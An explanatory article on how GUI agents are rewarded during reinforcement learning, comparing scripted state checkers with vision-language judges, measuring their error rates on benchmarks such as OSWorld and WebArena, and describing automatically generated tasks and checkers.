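# Scripted state checks and vision-language judges as rewards for GUI agents

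## How a GUI agent is trained and where its reward comes from

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface (the windows, menus and buttons that people use). The agent receives a written instruction and a screenshot, and outputs a mouse or keyboard action. The computer carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the agent signals that the task is finished. Most GUI agents are vision-language models, which are neural networks that take images and text as input. Because they need only the screen, they can operate programs that have no programming interface.

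Researchers often test these agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop applications. When *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while computer science students who had not used the software before completed about 72%. By May 2026, agents scored much higher on a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) listed 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported 72.6% for its own agent, which was trained from a base model that scored 62.2%, using a short phase of imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

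In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Unlike chess, whose rules determine the reward, a desktop computer has no built-in way to score a task, so the people who train a GUI agent have to build a way to check whether the task was done.

### One attempt, from instruction to final state

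In a small example task, a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) is running LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program. The open workbook, budget.ods, has a single sheet named Sheet1. The agent's instruction is: "Rename Sheet1 to March, save the workbook, and export it as a PDF to the same folder."

A good attempt takes about ten actions. The agent double-clicks the sheet's tab, types the new name, presses Enter, and saves the workbook with Ctrl+S. Then it opens the File menu, chooses Export As and Export as PDF, clicks Export in the options window and Save in the next window, and ends the attempt with a special action, DONE. This is slightly longer than usual for OSWorld. The median task takes six steps, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OSWorld also provides an action called FAIL, for tasks the agent considers impossible, and it stops any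 attempt that reaches a step limit (15 in the original experiments).

The attempt produces a trajectory, which is the record of screenshots, actions and any text the agent wrote. It also leaves the machine in a final state. In this example, a folder holds budget.ods, which now has a sheet named March, and a new file, budget.pdf.

Now suppose the agent forgets Ctrl+S but does everything else correctly. The PDF is in the folder and the tab on the screen shows "March", so the final screenshot looks nearly the same as after a successful attempt. But the workbook on disk still contains Sheet1, because Calc holds the change in memory until somebody saves it. *HybridCUA*, a 2026 paper on agents that combine the screen with the command line, tells the agent in its Calc instructions that only the saved file carries the document's state.

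The usual formal description of the problem allows for this gap. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the state of the environment, which includes files, databases and application memory, from the observation, which is the part of the state that reaches the agent, typically a screenshot. Whether the task was done depends on the state, but the agent and anyone who reads its trajectory have only observations.

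### The training loop

Before each attempt, the training software resets the machine. OSWorld restores a snapshot, a stored copy of the whole virtual machine, and then runs setup commands that download the task's files and open the right applications. Several attempts can then start from the same point, which makes them comparable. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, so eight attempts at the March task will produce eight different trajectories. Each trajectory receives a score, the scores determine how the model is updated, and the updated model attempts the next tasks.

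A common method for the update is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

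Suppose two of the eight attempts at the March task score 1 and six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the actions in the two successful trajectories more probable and those in the six failed ones less probable, within a limit on how far one update can move the model.

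The size of the push depends on how rare success is within the group:

| Attempts scored 1, out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A single success on a hard task changes the model a lot. In the last row, every attempt has the same score, so the group contributes nothing to learning. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of errors in automatic rewards, describes variants that address parts of this. DAPO discards such groups, and Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. The review also points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the scoring procedure accepts, including mistakes. If one of the six failures above wrongly received a 1, its advantage would go from −0.58 to +1.29.

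*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents of 7 and 8 billion parameters on OSWorld tasks, with one agent for each of three groups of applications and 12 to 24 training tasks per group. Each training step used a batch of eight tasks, with eight attempts per task and up to 15 actions per attempt. A run of 75 steps took about a day on eight A100 graphics processors and required 64 scores per step, or 4,800 in total. A person couldn't label that many attempts without holding up training, so the scoring has to be automatic.

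In that run, all the actions of an attempt shared one advantage, as is normal with an outcome reward, which gives the whole attempt a single score. If the agent opened the wrong menu, closed it again and then finished the March task, training would reinforce the detour as much as the useful clicks. *ComputerRL* (2025) assigns rewards to single actions, but they still depend on the outcome. A correctly formatted action that contributes to a solved attempt gets 1, and every action in a failed attempt gets 0.

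### What a checker and a judge can observe

The score comes from either state-checking or LLM-as-judge, which *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes as the two mainstream rewards for GUI tasks.

A checker is a script that inspects the machine after the attempt. For the March task, it would open budget.ods on disk, read the sheet's name, and look for budget.pdf in the same folder. Because it reads the saved file, it would catch the agent that forgot to save. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, checks LibreOffice tasks by reading the internal structure of the saved documents, because the final screen may not show everything the task required.

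The script would detect the agent's failure to save the file only if nothing else saved it first. OSWorld runs some commands between the end of an attempt and the check, and these can include saving open files so that the script can retrieve them. In the March task, such a command would save the file, and the script would not detect the agent's mistake.

A checker also tests only what its author thought to test. OSWorld's documentation gives a task close to the running example, saving a web page as a PDF on the desktop with the default filename. The checker fetches the file from one exact path and compares it with a reference PDF made from the same page. Requiring that path is fair because the instruction specifies the filename. The March instruction specifies only the folder, so an agent could follow it and name its export march.pdf, but a checker that looked only for budget.pdf would give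 it 0. Checkers can also give partial credit. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a Calc task that asks for a formula and a number format, and the checker gives 0.5 to a workbook that has only one of the two.

A judge is a vision-language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent carried out the instruction. It doesn't need a separate script for each task, and it can accept either march.pdf or budget.pdf as the filename. It can also examine the steps the agent took, which a script that checks only the final state cannot do. However, the judge has no access to the machine. If no screenshot shows the contents of the saved file, it has to infer them, for instance from whether the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

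How much a judge can infer depends on how much of the trajectory it receives. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) trains its agent with a judge that receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. The only sign of the missing Ctrl+S in that screenshot would be the small mark that Calc displays when a document has unsaved changes. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang and Lu of CUA-Gym) describes checkers as precise but brittle, and judges that only read recordings as flexible but limited to what the recording shows. Its own judge can send a second agent into the live machine to look for missing evidence.

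### How to measure a scorer's errors

Researchers measure how often a checker or judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same attempts. The counts below are invented and describe 200 attempts, of which 80 actually succeeded.

| | Attempt really succeeded | Attempt really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scored it a success | 72 | 24 | 96 |
| Judge scored it a failure | 8 | 96 | 104 |
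| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The 24 failed attempts that the judge accepted are false positives. The 8 successful attempts that it rejected are false negatives. The usual measures all follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded: 72 ÷ 96 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepted: 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90.
- The false positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge accepted: 24 ÷ 120 = 0.20. The false negative rate is the share of real successes that it rejected: 8 ÷ 80 = 0.10.
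- Accuracy, or plain agreement, is the share of all verdicts that match the label: (72 + 96) ÷ 200 = 0.84.
- F1, which many papers report, combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82.

This judge accepts failures more readily than it rejects successes (0.20 against 0.10), a tendency known as leniency bias.

Cohen's kappa corrects plain agreement for chance. The judge accepts 48% of the attempts and the human labelers accept 40%. If their decisions were independent, both would accept 0.48 × 0.40 = 19.2% of the attempts and both would reject 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2%, so they would agree on 50.4% by chance. They actually agree on 84%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.84 − 0.504) ÷ (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.68. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

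A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, even when the judge's recall and false positive rate stay the same. If the same judge scores 200 attempts at harder tasks, of which only 20 succeed, and its recall and false positive rate don't change, it accepts 18 successes and 36 failures. Its precision drops from 0.75 to 0.33, so two out of three rewards go to failed attempts. Accuracy falls only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, while kappa falls to 0.40. A judge that rejected all 200 attempts would have an accuracy of 0.90 and a kappa of 0. A precision figure measured with one agent on one set of tasks does not carry over to a weaker agent or harder tasks.

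The table assumes that human labels are the ground truth. Some studies, including the VeriCUA experiments, use a checker's verdict instead, so their "agreement" measures agreement with a script that can itself be wrong.

### Where else the scores go

The same scores are also used to select examples for imitation. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a model makes many attempts, those marked as failures by a scorer are discarded, and the model trains on the rest. The imitation phase of CUA-Gym was similar, but Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt the tasks and kept only the 3,578 successful trajectories. If the judge from the first table were the filter, 24 of the 96 retained demonstrations would be failed attempts.

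Benchmarks use the same kind of scoring. With that judge, an agent whose true success rate is 40% would score 48%. Checkers distort results too. XLANG, the research group that maintains OSWorld, dealt with more than 300 issues in the original benchmark before releasing OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. These included web pages that had changed, ambiguous tasks and evaluation that was not robust enough.

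Longer tasks leave more room for such errors. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG released in June 2026, grades each task on an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints. On its *OSWorld 2.0* page, Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if every checkpoint passes. If each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of flawless attempts would count as failures.

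## How scripted state checks work and where they go wrong

Each OSWorld task has a configuration file that specifies how to set up the machine, what to run after the agent stops, what to fetch from the machine, and how to score what was fetched. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 scoring functions for the 369 tasks because applications store the results of an agent's work in different places.

### A checker from setup to score

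The setup stage restores the snapshot and opens the task's files. It may also press keys to simulate work in progress, because real requests for help often come in the middle of a task. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task that asks the agent to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. The setup script presses the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading when the keystrokes arrive, the cursor ends up somewhere else. The agent can then follow the instruction exactly and still produce a document that doesn't match the reference.

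After the agent's attempt, commands may save open files, bring a window to the front, or reopen an application so that the evidence is available to the next stage.

A function called a getter then fetches that evidence. For LibreOffice tasks, it usually fetches the saved document. For the email program Thunderbird, it reads the files in the user's profile folder and decrypts the stored account details. For Chrome, it connects a browser-automation tool to the running browser. If the agent has written an email but not sent it, the getter reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of the elements on the screen, intended mainly for screen readers. When an answer changes over time, as a researcher's citation count does, the getter looks up the current value on the web.

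Finally, an evaluator function compares the evidence with an expected value or a reference file and returns a score from 0 to 1. For the March task, the whole checker could look like this:

```
setup
    restore the snapshot
    copy budget.ods into /home/user/reports
    open budget.ods in Calc

after the attempt
    (nothing: saving here would hide a forgotten Ctrl+S)

get
    book = budget.ods, as stored on disk
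    pdfs = all PDF files in /home/user/reports

score
    if the sheet names in book are not exactly ["March"]: return 0
    if no file in pdfs opens as a valid PDF: return 0
    return 1
```

This version accepts any filename for the PDF, but it would also give a score of 1 to an agent that deleted every figure in the workbook, renamed the sheet and exported a blank page. Comparing the cells with the original workbook would catch the deletion, and comparing the PDF with a reference export would catch the blank page. But a strict comparison would also reject a good PDF exported with different image compression. Whoever writes a checker has to decide which differences matter before seeing what agents will do.

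### Checks on phones and websites

AndroidWorld (Rawles et al., 2024), a benchmark of tasks in Android apps, works in much the same way on an emulated phone. Its scripts set up the phone before an attempt and read the phone's files, system settings and app databases afterwards. To check that the agent added a calendar event, a script can search the calendar app's database for an entry with the right title and time.

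On the web, a checker can look at the final page's address, the agent's answer, or the records behind the site. WebArena is a set of tasks on six self-hosted websites, including a shop and a forum. Its checks match the agent's answer against a string, match the final address, or run a small program on the page's HTML, according to *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025). An address shows only that the agent reached a page, not that it did anything there.

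WorkArena's tasks take place in ServiceNow, a platform for office work such as IT requests. The benchmark's scripts check ServiceNow's records and fields directly, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026). That requires access to the site's data, which benchmark developers don't have for a live bank or email provider. OSWorld 2.0 (XLANG Lab, 2026) solves this by hosting imitations of such services. Each imitation keeps its state in a structured form. When the attempt ends, the grader reads this state and any files the agent uploaded.

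### Correct work that checkers reject

Many false negatives come from valid solutions that the checker's author did not foresee. One OSWorld task asks the agent to join two CSV files without saying what to do with the second file's header row. Another asks for double spacing in a document's first two paragraphs, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs at once also changes the spacing of the empty line, but formatting them one at a time does not. XLANG Lab judged both results correct. It also found agents that customized the background of the code editor VS Code by installing an extension, in a task marked as impossible.

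Formatting causes similar errors. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. Lù and colleagues point out that an agent fails if it names Acadia National Park in a full sentence, because the checker requires exactly "Acadia National Park". Some of the original OSWorld checkers rejected spreadsheets over a dollar sign in a currency cell, or over a formula that differed from the reference but gave the same result.

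A checker can also go out of date while the task stays the same. Speedtest.net removed the CSV export that one OSWorld task relied on, Apple changed the address format of its product comparison page, and a car rental site began showing CAPTCHAs. Wan and colleagues note that the stored answer to a question about a company's chief executive becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one, and that a script that reads an application's internal state can stop working when a new version stores that state differently.

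XLANG's team of about ten people spent two months repairing problems like these for OSWorld-Verified. They mostly changed the evaluator and kept the instruction, so that scores would remain comparable. They added alternative reference solutions and gave full marks for matching any of them. When a task asked for a color, they accepted a range of shades, and they replaced some all-or-nothing document comparisons with a similarity score. For web tasks, they often checked the page's address instead of its HTML, which changes more often. In other cases they narrowed the instruction, such as by requiring the agent to use only the built-in features of GIMP, an image editor.

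### Failed work that checkers accept

Looser comparisons reduce false negatives but can accept more failed attempts. In one example from the OSWorld 2.0 paper, the task is to find the shortest walking route. If the evaluator checks only the points along the way, it also accepts a driving route through the same points.

Agent developers are also less likely to report false positives. They have good reason to report that a checker rejected correct work, but much less reason to report an undeserved success. XLANG's list of problems came from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, and most of the specific cases XLANG describes are false negatives or tasks that had stopped working.

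One way to look for false positives is to give a checker work that contains a known error. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Grades the Graders?* at Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Coding models had written 603 checkers for Scale's office tasks, and all of them gave full marks to the reference answers. The researchers then changed the most important number in the deliverables of 38 tasks. None of the 38 checkers failed the altered work, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but it was one item among many in a weighted average, so the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. We can infer little from this about how often OSWorld's hand-written checkers miss such errors, but it shows that a checker can pass the usual test of accepting a correct answer and still accept a badly wrong one.

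### How often checkers are wrong

Lù and colleagues compared the official checkers of five web benchmarks with human experts' labels for 1,302 attempts. The checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. For every 100 attempts that the experts judged successful, the checkers accepted about 56, and they also accepted about 11 attempts that the experts judged to be failures. The human labels are imperfect too. When a second expert labeled some of the WebArena attempts, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them.

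Dong and colleagues examined 150 attempts that checkers had scored as failures. Two AI models labeled all of them, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. They concluded that 16 of the 150 attempts (10.7%) had actually succeeded and that another 7 (4.7%) had failed because the task was broken. One broken OSWorld task required the agent to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Because the sample contained only recorded failures, the study could not measure false positives.

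The table combines the precision figures from Lù and colleagues with the counts from Dong and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Precision | Rejected attempts that had succeeded | Rejected attempts at broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answer, address, page content | 79.0% | 5 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 85.2% | 3 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow records and fields | 100.0% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
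| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the open web | 25.0% | 0 of 23 | 5 of 23 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Final state of the machine | not measured | 8 of 57 | 2 of 57 |

The two studies agree well on WebArena. Their figures, a recall near 56% and an error rate of 5 in 23, look very different because recall is the share of real successes that the checkers accepted, while Dong and colleagues measured errors as a share of rejected attempts, most of which really failed. Across four agents, the experts in Lù and colleagues' study judged an average of about 38% of WebArena attempts successful, and the checkers accepted about 26%. The checkers' precision was 79%, so about 21% of all attempts were real successes that they accepted, and another 17% or 18% were real successes that they rejected. The checkers rejected 74% of attempts in total, so roughly 24% of their rejections were wrong, close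 to the 22% that Dong and colleagues found.

WorkArena has the best results in the table, which suggests that reading a site's records is safer than matching an answer. But the advantage doesn't hold for WorkArena++, a set of longer tasks on the same platform. Precision fell to 83.3% there, and the checkers accepted 4.6% of the attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the experts counted 18.4% as successes.

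The errors can also change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, 33.3%. Under the checkers, GPT-4o scored 25.6%, below Qwen2.5-VL's 29.5%.

For OSWorld, 8 of 57 rejections (14%) were wrong after the 2025 repairs. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%. If 14% of rejections were wrong for an agent that scores 60%, its real success rate would be about 66%, assuming none of its recorded successes were false.

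Wan and colleagues examined cases where a checker and a judge disagreed. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, judge about 1,000 attempts from OmniGUIRewardBench, a collection of GUI trajectories labeled by checkers. A person then reviewed the 71 attempts on which Codex and the checkers disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which source, and sided with Codex more often. A checker's verdict is therefore a poor way to settle a dispute with a strong judge. This doesn't mean that checkers are usually wrong, since they agreed with Codex on about 93% of the attempts, though nobody reviewed those for errors that both had made.

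### How OSWorld 2.0 grades long tasks

OSWorld 2.0 uses a grader designed to reduce many of these problems. It compares the final state with all of a task's checkpoints, regardless of the order in which the agent worked. Most checkpoints are scripts. For checks that are hard to script, such as whether an email suits its context, a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. Those answers make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

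Before release, the team also tested the graders for false positives and false negatives. A coding agent wrote tests for each grader, two people completed each task, and several strong agents attempted it, which revealed solutions the team hadn't expected. If a task had a limited set of correct outputs, the team could loosen the check to accept all of them. Otherwise, they made the instruction more specific or removed the task.

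Shi and colleagues argue that serious faults remain, and give two examples. In task 010, the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist from ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0, while two weaker models scored 1. In task 018, the agent schedules a meeting using email and a calendar. Shi and colleagues say that a small difference in formatting or timing reduces the score to zero, the same score as an agent that did nothing. Scale has a commercial interest in this criticism because their article recommends Scale's own method of building graders. OSWorld 2.0 also has a commercial connection, since its paper thanks Snorkel AI, another data company, as a research and data partner.

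The paper's results show that all-or-nothing grading is not typical of the benchmark. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but averaged 54.8%. If every grader returned only 0 or 1, the two figures would be equal. The paper does list task 010 among the tasks that require an exact final state or format, which is consistent with the criticism of that task. The reversed ranking is weaker evidence, because a strong model can make a real mistake that weaker models happen to avoid. The formatting difference in task 018 sounds like an error the team's audits should have caught. Whether a timing difference deserves a zero depends on how precisely the instruction specified the time.

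The OSWorld 2.0 paper also reports a scoring error in its own benchmark. In task 024, an agent filling in a visa application noticed that a bank certificate showed too little money, asked the user for a new one and submitted the form. It lost points only because the evaluator didn't treat equivalent values as the same. An AI model labeled the trajectories of four agents, and people checked the labels. Depending on the agent, 31% to 43% of attempts were labeled as having a possible mismatch between the intended task state and the state that the environment or grader recorded. That category includes expired sessions and unexpected resets as well as scoring errors, so these percentages are not error rates for the graders.

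Partial credit avoids the harsh result in task 010, but a decisive error may lower the score by only a few percent, as with the altered documents in Scale's experiment. Shi and colleagues recommend a strict pass-or-fail test for the essential facts and partial credit for the rest. In the March task, a workbook with altered figures would then score 0, even if the agent had renamed the sheet and exported the PDF correctly.

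## What checkers cost to write and how far they can be generated

A training task needs an instruction, a starting state and a checker that all fit together. According to Wang and colleagues, who developed CUA-Gym, an expert needs hours to build one by hand.

Xie and colleagues report that nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over three months on OSWorld's 369 tasks. A starting state took about one hour to prepare, and a checker took about two hours to write and test. Much of the remaining time went into finding realistic tasks and double-checking the finished ones. *OS-Omni*, whose 300 tasks cover six platforms, needed 30 graduate students for two months.

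| Tasks | Number | Person-hours | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, one application | 268 | 650 | 2.4 |
| OSWorld, several applications | 101 | 750 | 7.4 |
| OSWorld, all tasks, with 400 hours of double-checking | 369 | 1,800 | 4.9 |
| OS-Omni, with 400 hours of double-checking | 300 | 2,800 | 9.3 |

OSWorld tasks that combine several applications took about three times as long as the others. Tasks are also getting longer, which gives a checker more to cover. The OSWorld 2.0 paper reports that its tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original benchmark.

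A benchmark is small enough to write by hand, but a training set needs far more tasks. CUA-Gym contains 32,112 tasks. At OSWorld's rate of 4.9 hours per task, writing that many by hand would take one person about 157,000 hours, or 78 years of full-time work.

A checker written for a task template can score many variants of the same task. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) has 116 tasks across 20 apps, with blanks that the software fills at random. In one task, the agent creates a note with a given name and text, then sends the text to a given phone number. The checker awards half the score for the note and half for the message, whatever the name, text and number are. Such a checker takes more effort to write than a fixed one because it has to be correct for every combination. However many variants a template produces, they all exercise the same skill.

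Unlike a scripted check, a judge can be used for every task, so the design work doesn't have to be repeated for each one. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a judge called the Universal Verifier. One expert developed its code and prompts, about 3,000 and 2,000 lines respectively, by repeated revision.

### Tasks that scripts cannot reach

More labour doesn't help if a script can't read the state it needs to check. Live websites require logins and limit how often users can send requests, and people training an agent can't reset them before each attempt. Closed apps keep much of their state on the company's servers. In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) couldn't read the internal state of WeChat mini-apps, small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app, so they had to use a judge when they trained an agent on the live apps. AndroidWorld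 avoids the problem by using only apps that need no login and can store their data on the phone, which rules out most banking and shopping apps.

Scripted checks also cannot score stored trajectories, because the machine that produced them is no longer available. A script that reads a phone's database, for example, cannot run on old screenshots. Android in the Wild, a collection of human demonstrations, covers about 30,000 tasks, but Rawles and colleagues list no reward method for it.

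In open-ended work, the final state is available, but there may be no rule for judging it. A script can count the slides in a presentation but can't assess whether the argument makes sense. Shi and colleagues add that relying on scripts limits people to setting tasks whose outcomes code can test.

### How CUA-Gym generates tasks and checkers

CUA-Gym replaces most of the human labour with coding agents. A program called the Orchestrator starts two virtual machines for each task. An agent called the Generator writes one script that creates the starting state on the first machine and another that creates the correct final state on the second. A separate agent, the Discriminator, writes the checker. It receives the instruction and can inspect both states, but cannot access the Generator's scripts or working folder.

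The Orchestrator accepts the task only if both of the Generator's scripts run without an error and the checker gives the starting state exactly 0 and the finished state exactly 1. The checker's code must also contain no forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points merely because a file exists or returning a fixed score without looking at the machine. If any condition fails, the agents revise their work, for up to five rounds. Wang and colleagues found that tasks still failing after that mostly had ambiguous or impossible instructions, which more rounds would not fix.

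Building the finished state and writing the checker are separate roles because an agent that does both tends to write a checker that depends on how it built the state. Suppose a single agent prepared the March task by creating a new workbook with a Python library and saving the export as budget.pdf. Its checker might require that exact filename, or some detail of the file that only the library produces, and an agent that did the task properly in Calc could fail. The Discriminator has no record of how the Generator built the files, so it has to work out the requirements from the instruction. But it can inspect the finished state, so it could still see the name budget.pdf and treat it as a requirement.

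Tasks that meet the five conditions then go through two filters. First, several language models from different developers review each task and vote on it, which removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts each remaining task several times, and both the checker and a judge score each attempt. If the two disagree too much, the checker goes back to the Discriminator for revision. If both always give 0, the pipeline drops the task as probably unsolvable. This second filter removed another 1,278 tasks, bringing the total rejected to about 12% of the tasks that reached the filters. The trial runs can catch a checker that rejects all correct work, but they also remove any sound task that is too hard for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

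In one published example, the agent must pad employee numbers to five digits with a spreadsheet formula. The checker gives 0.4 points for the right formula in the first row, 0.3 for the same formula in the other rows, and 0.3 if each formula refers to the correct cell. The script also includes a function that saves open work before the check, which could hide the agent's failure to save it.

### Mock applications

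The 32,112 tasks run in 110 environments: 16 desktop applications and 94 mock web applications. Like the imitation services in OSWorld 2.0, the mocks stand in for real products, such as a chat service or an online shop's administration page. Wang and colleagues had agents build the mocks too. One agent researches the real product and writes a specification, a second writes the code, and a third clicks through every button and field to report faults. The median mock has about 5,700 lines of code.

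Each mock has an interface that returns its initial state, its current state and a list of the differences. A checker for the chat application can read that list and award 0.25 points if the first channel's name has changed to "engineering". The setup script can load any starting state, so the same email application can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another.

The mocks leave out logins, network delays, request limits and rare server failures, so an agent trained on them gets no practice with these conditions, which it will meet on real websites.

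### What training on the generated tasks achieved

Wang and colleagues trained two agents on 10,858 of the tasks. The larger one reached 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a gain of about ten points, and the smaller one rose from 54.5% to 62.1%. The smaller agent scored about 53% after its imitation phase, so its gain came from the reinforcement learning that followed. The gains were smaller on WebArena, whose websites were not among the mocks. One agent rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the other from 54.0% to 56.0%.

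In a comparison of training sets with about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest set produced the best agent, and its performance had not levelled off. The largest runs used only one random seed each, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. The checkers were right often enough to be useful for training, but these results don't measure their error rate.

### Generating the application and its reward together

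GUI-Genesis, which Cao and colleagues built for WeChat tasks, uses one model to write both an application and its reward. An agent first attempts the task in the real mini-app. The model uses the screenshots and actions from that attempt to write a small web application that imitates the parts of the mini-app the task needs, along with a function that computes the reward from the application's internal variables. The model then reviews its own code and writes a test that performs the ideal sequence of actions. If the test fails, the model tries again, up to five attempts in total.

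The 1,118 environments cost \$302.12 to generate, or about \$0.27 each. About 83% passed the self-test. Cao and colleagues also kept the last version of those that didn't pass, so that the training tasks would match those of the agent trained on real apps.

Their illustration of a reward function shows the risk of testing only the ideal path. For the instruction "order a beef burger without onions", the reward is:

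reward = α × (burger in the cart) + (1 − α) × (no onion in the cart)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. With α = 0.5, a burger with onions scores 0.5, and so does an empty cart, because it contains no onion. This function would have failed CUA-Gym's rule that the starting state must score 0.

Cao and colleagues tested the trained agents on 149 tasks in the live mini-apps and had people judge the results. The base model succeeded on 36.9% of the tasks. Training on the live apps with a judge raised this to 40.9%, and training on the generated apps with generated rewards raised it to 42.3%. The two trained agents differ by only two tasks, so the safest conclusion is that training on the generated apps worked about as well as training on the live ones. Cao and colleagues estimate that 12,000 attempts on the live apps would cost more than \$28,000, nearly all of it for renting phones,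 while the generated apps run locally at negligible cost.

A checker can also be written after an attempt ends. Wang and colleagues, who developed VeriCUA, found that a system that writes a new checker for each AndroidWorld attempt takes about 100 seconds per attempt, about half of it spent on the writing. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts at one task, the size used to train the CUA-Gym agents, would need about 27 minutes of processing, whereas a checker written in advance can be reused for all 16.

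*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, has agents rebuild an existing application and derives its tests and their correct answers from the running original. Each test must pass on the original, and people review the tests before use. Most GUI tasks have no original to compare with.

### How good generated checkers are

The largest direct measurements come from agent tasks without a graphical interface. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote checkers for 222 tasks that involved calling functions, changing records or fixing code. The models received each task's instruction and environment but no correct solution. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 solutions known to be right or wrong.

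The models' checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepted 67.4% of correct ones. On tasks that change records, which are the closest to a GUI checker's work, the models' checkers accepted an average of only 27.7% of correct solutions.

Checkers that rejected everything accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions in the records of nine models. One task asked for a credit card application and a record of why the customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra's checker had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless lookup the task allowed, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tested its checker while writing it, but its test solution didn't use the lookup, and the test never produced a pass.

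Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *Veritas*, a system designed to write better checkers. Veritas gives a coding agent a list of the evidence its checker will receive, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles, such as testing the result rather than the method. Its checkers agreed with the official ones more closely than did those from seven ordinary coding-agent setups using the same model, but on command-line tasks they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. On customer-service tasks, Cohen's kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.25 when the researchers removed the nine principles, because the agent added more conditions and its checkers rejected more correct work.

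Zhang and colleagues audited the official verdicts before using them as ground truth. They found that official checkers tended to accept wrong work. When Yin and colleagues screened their sources, they discarded 45 of 267 tasks because the official checkers or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of those tasks, the checker counted skipped tests as passed.

Scale AI's experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since none of its checkers rejected the altered documents. But those checkers had already accepted a reference answer, which rules out any checker that rejects everything. The experiment also tested only damaged documents, so it could not show whether the checkers would reject valid alternatives. CUA-Gym likewise requires every checker to accept a finished state, so its remaining errors are more likely to resemble Scale's than those in VerifierBench. Confirming this would require testing its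 checkers on both flawed solutions and valid alternatives.

### Testing a checker with deliberate errors

Mutation testing can find such faults. Software engineers use it to evaluate their tests by putting a small error into a program and seeing whether any test fails. The equivalent for a checker is to change one thing in correct work, as Scale did, and see whether the score falls.

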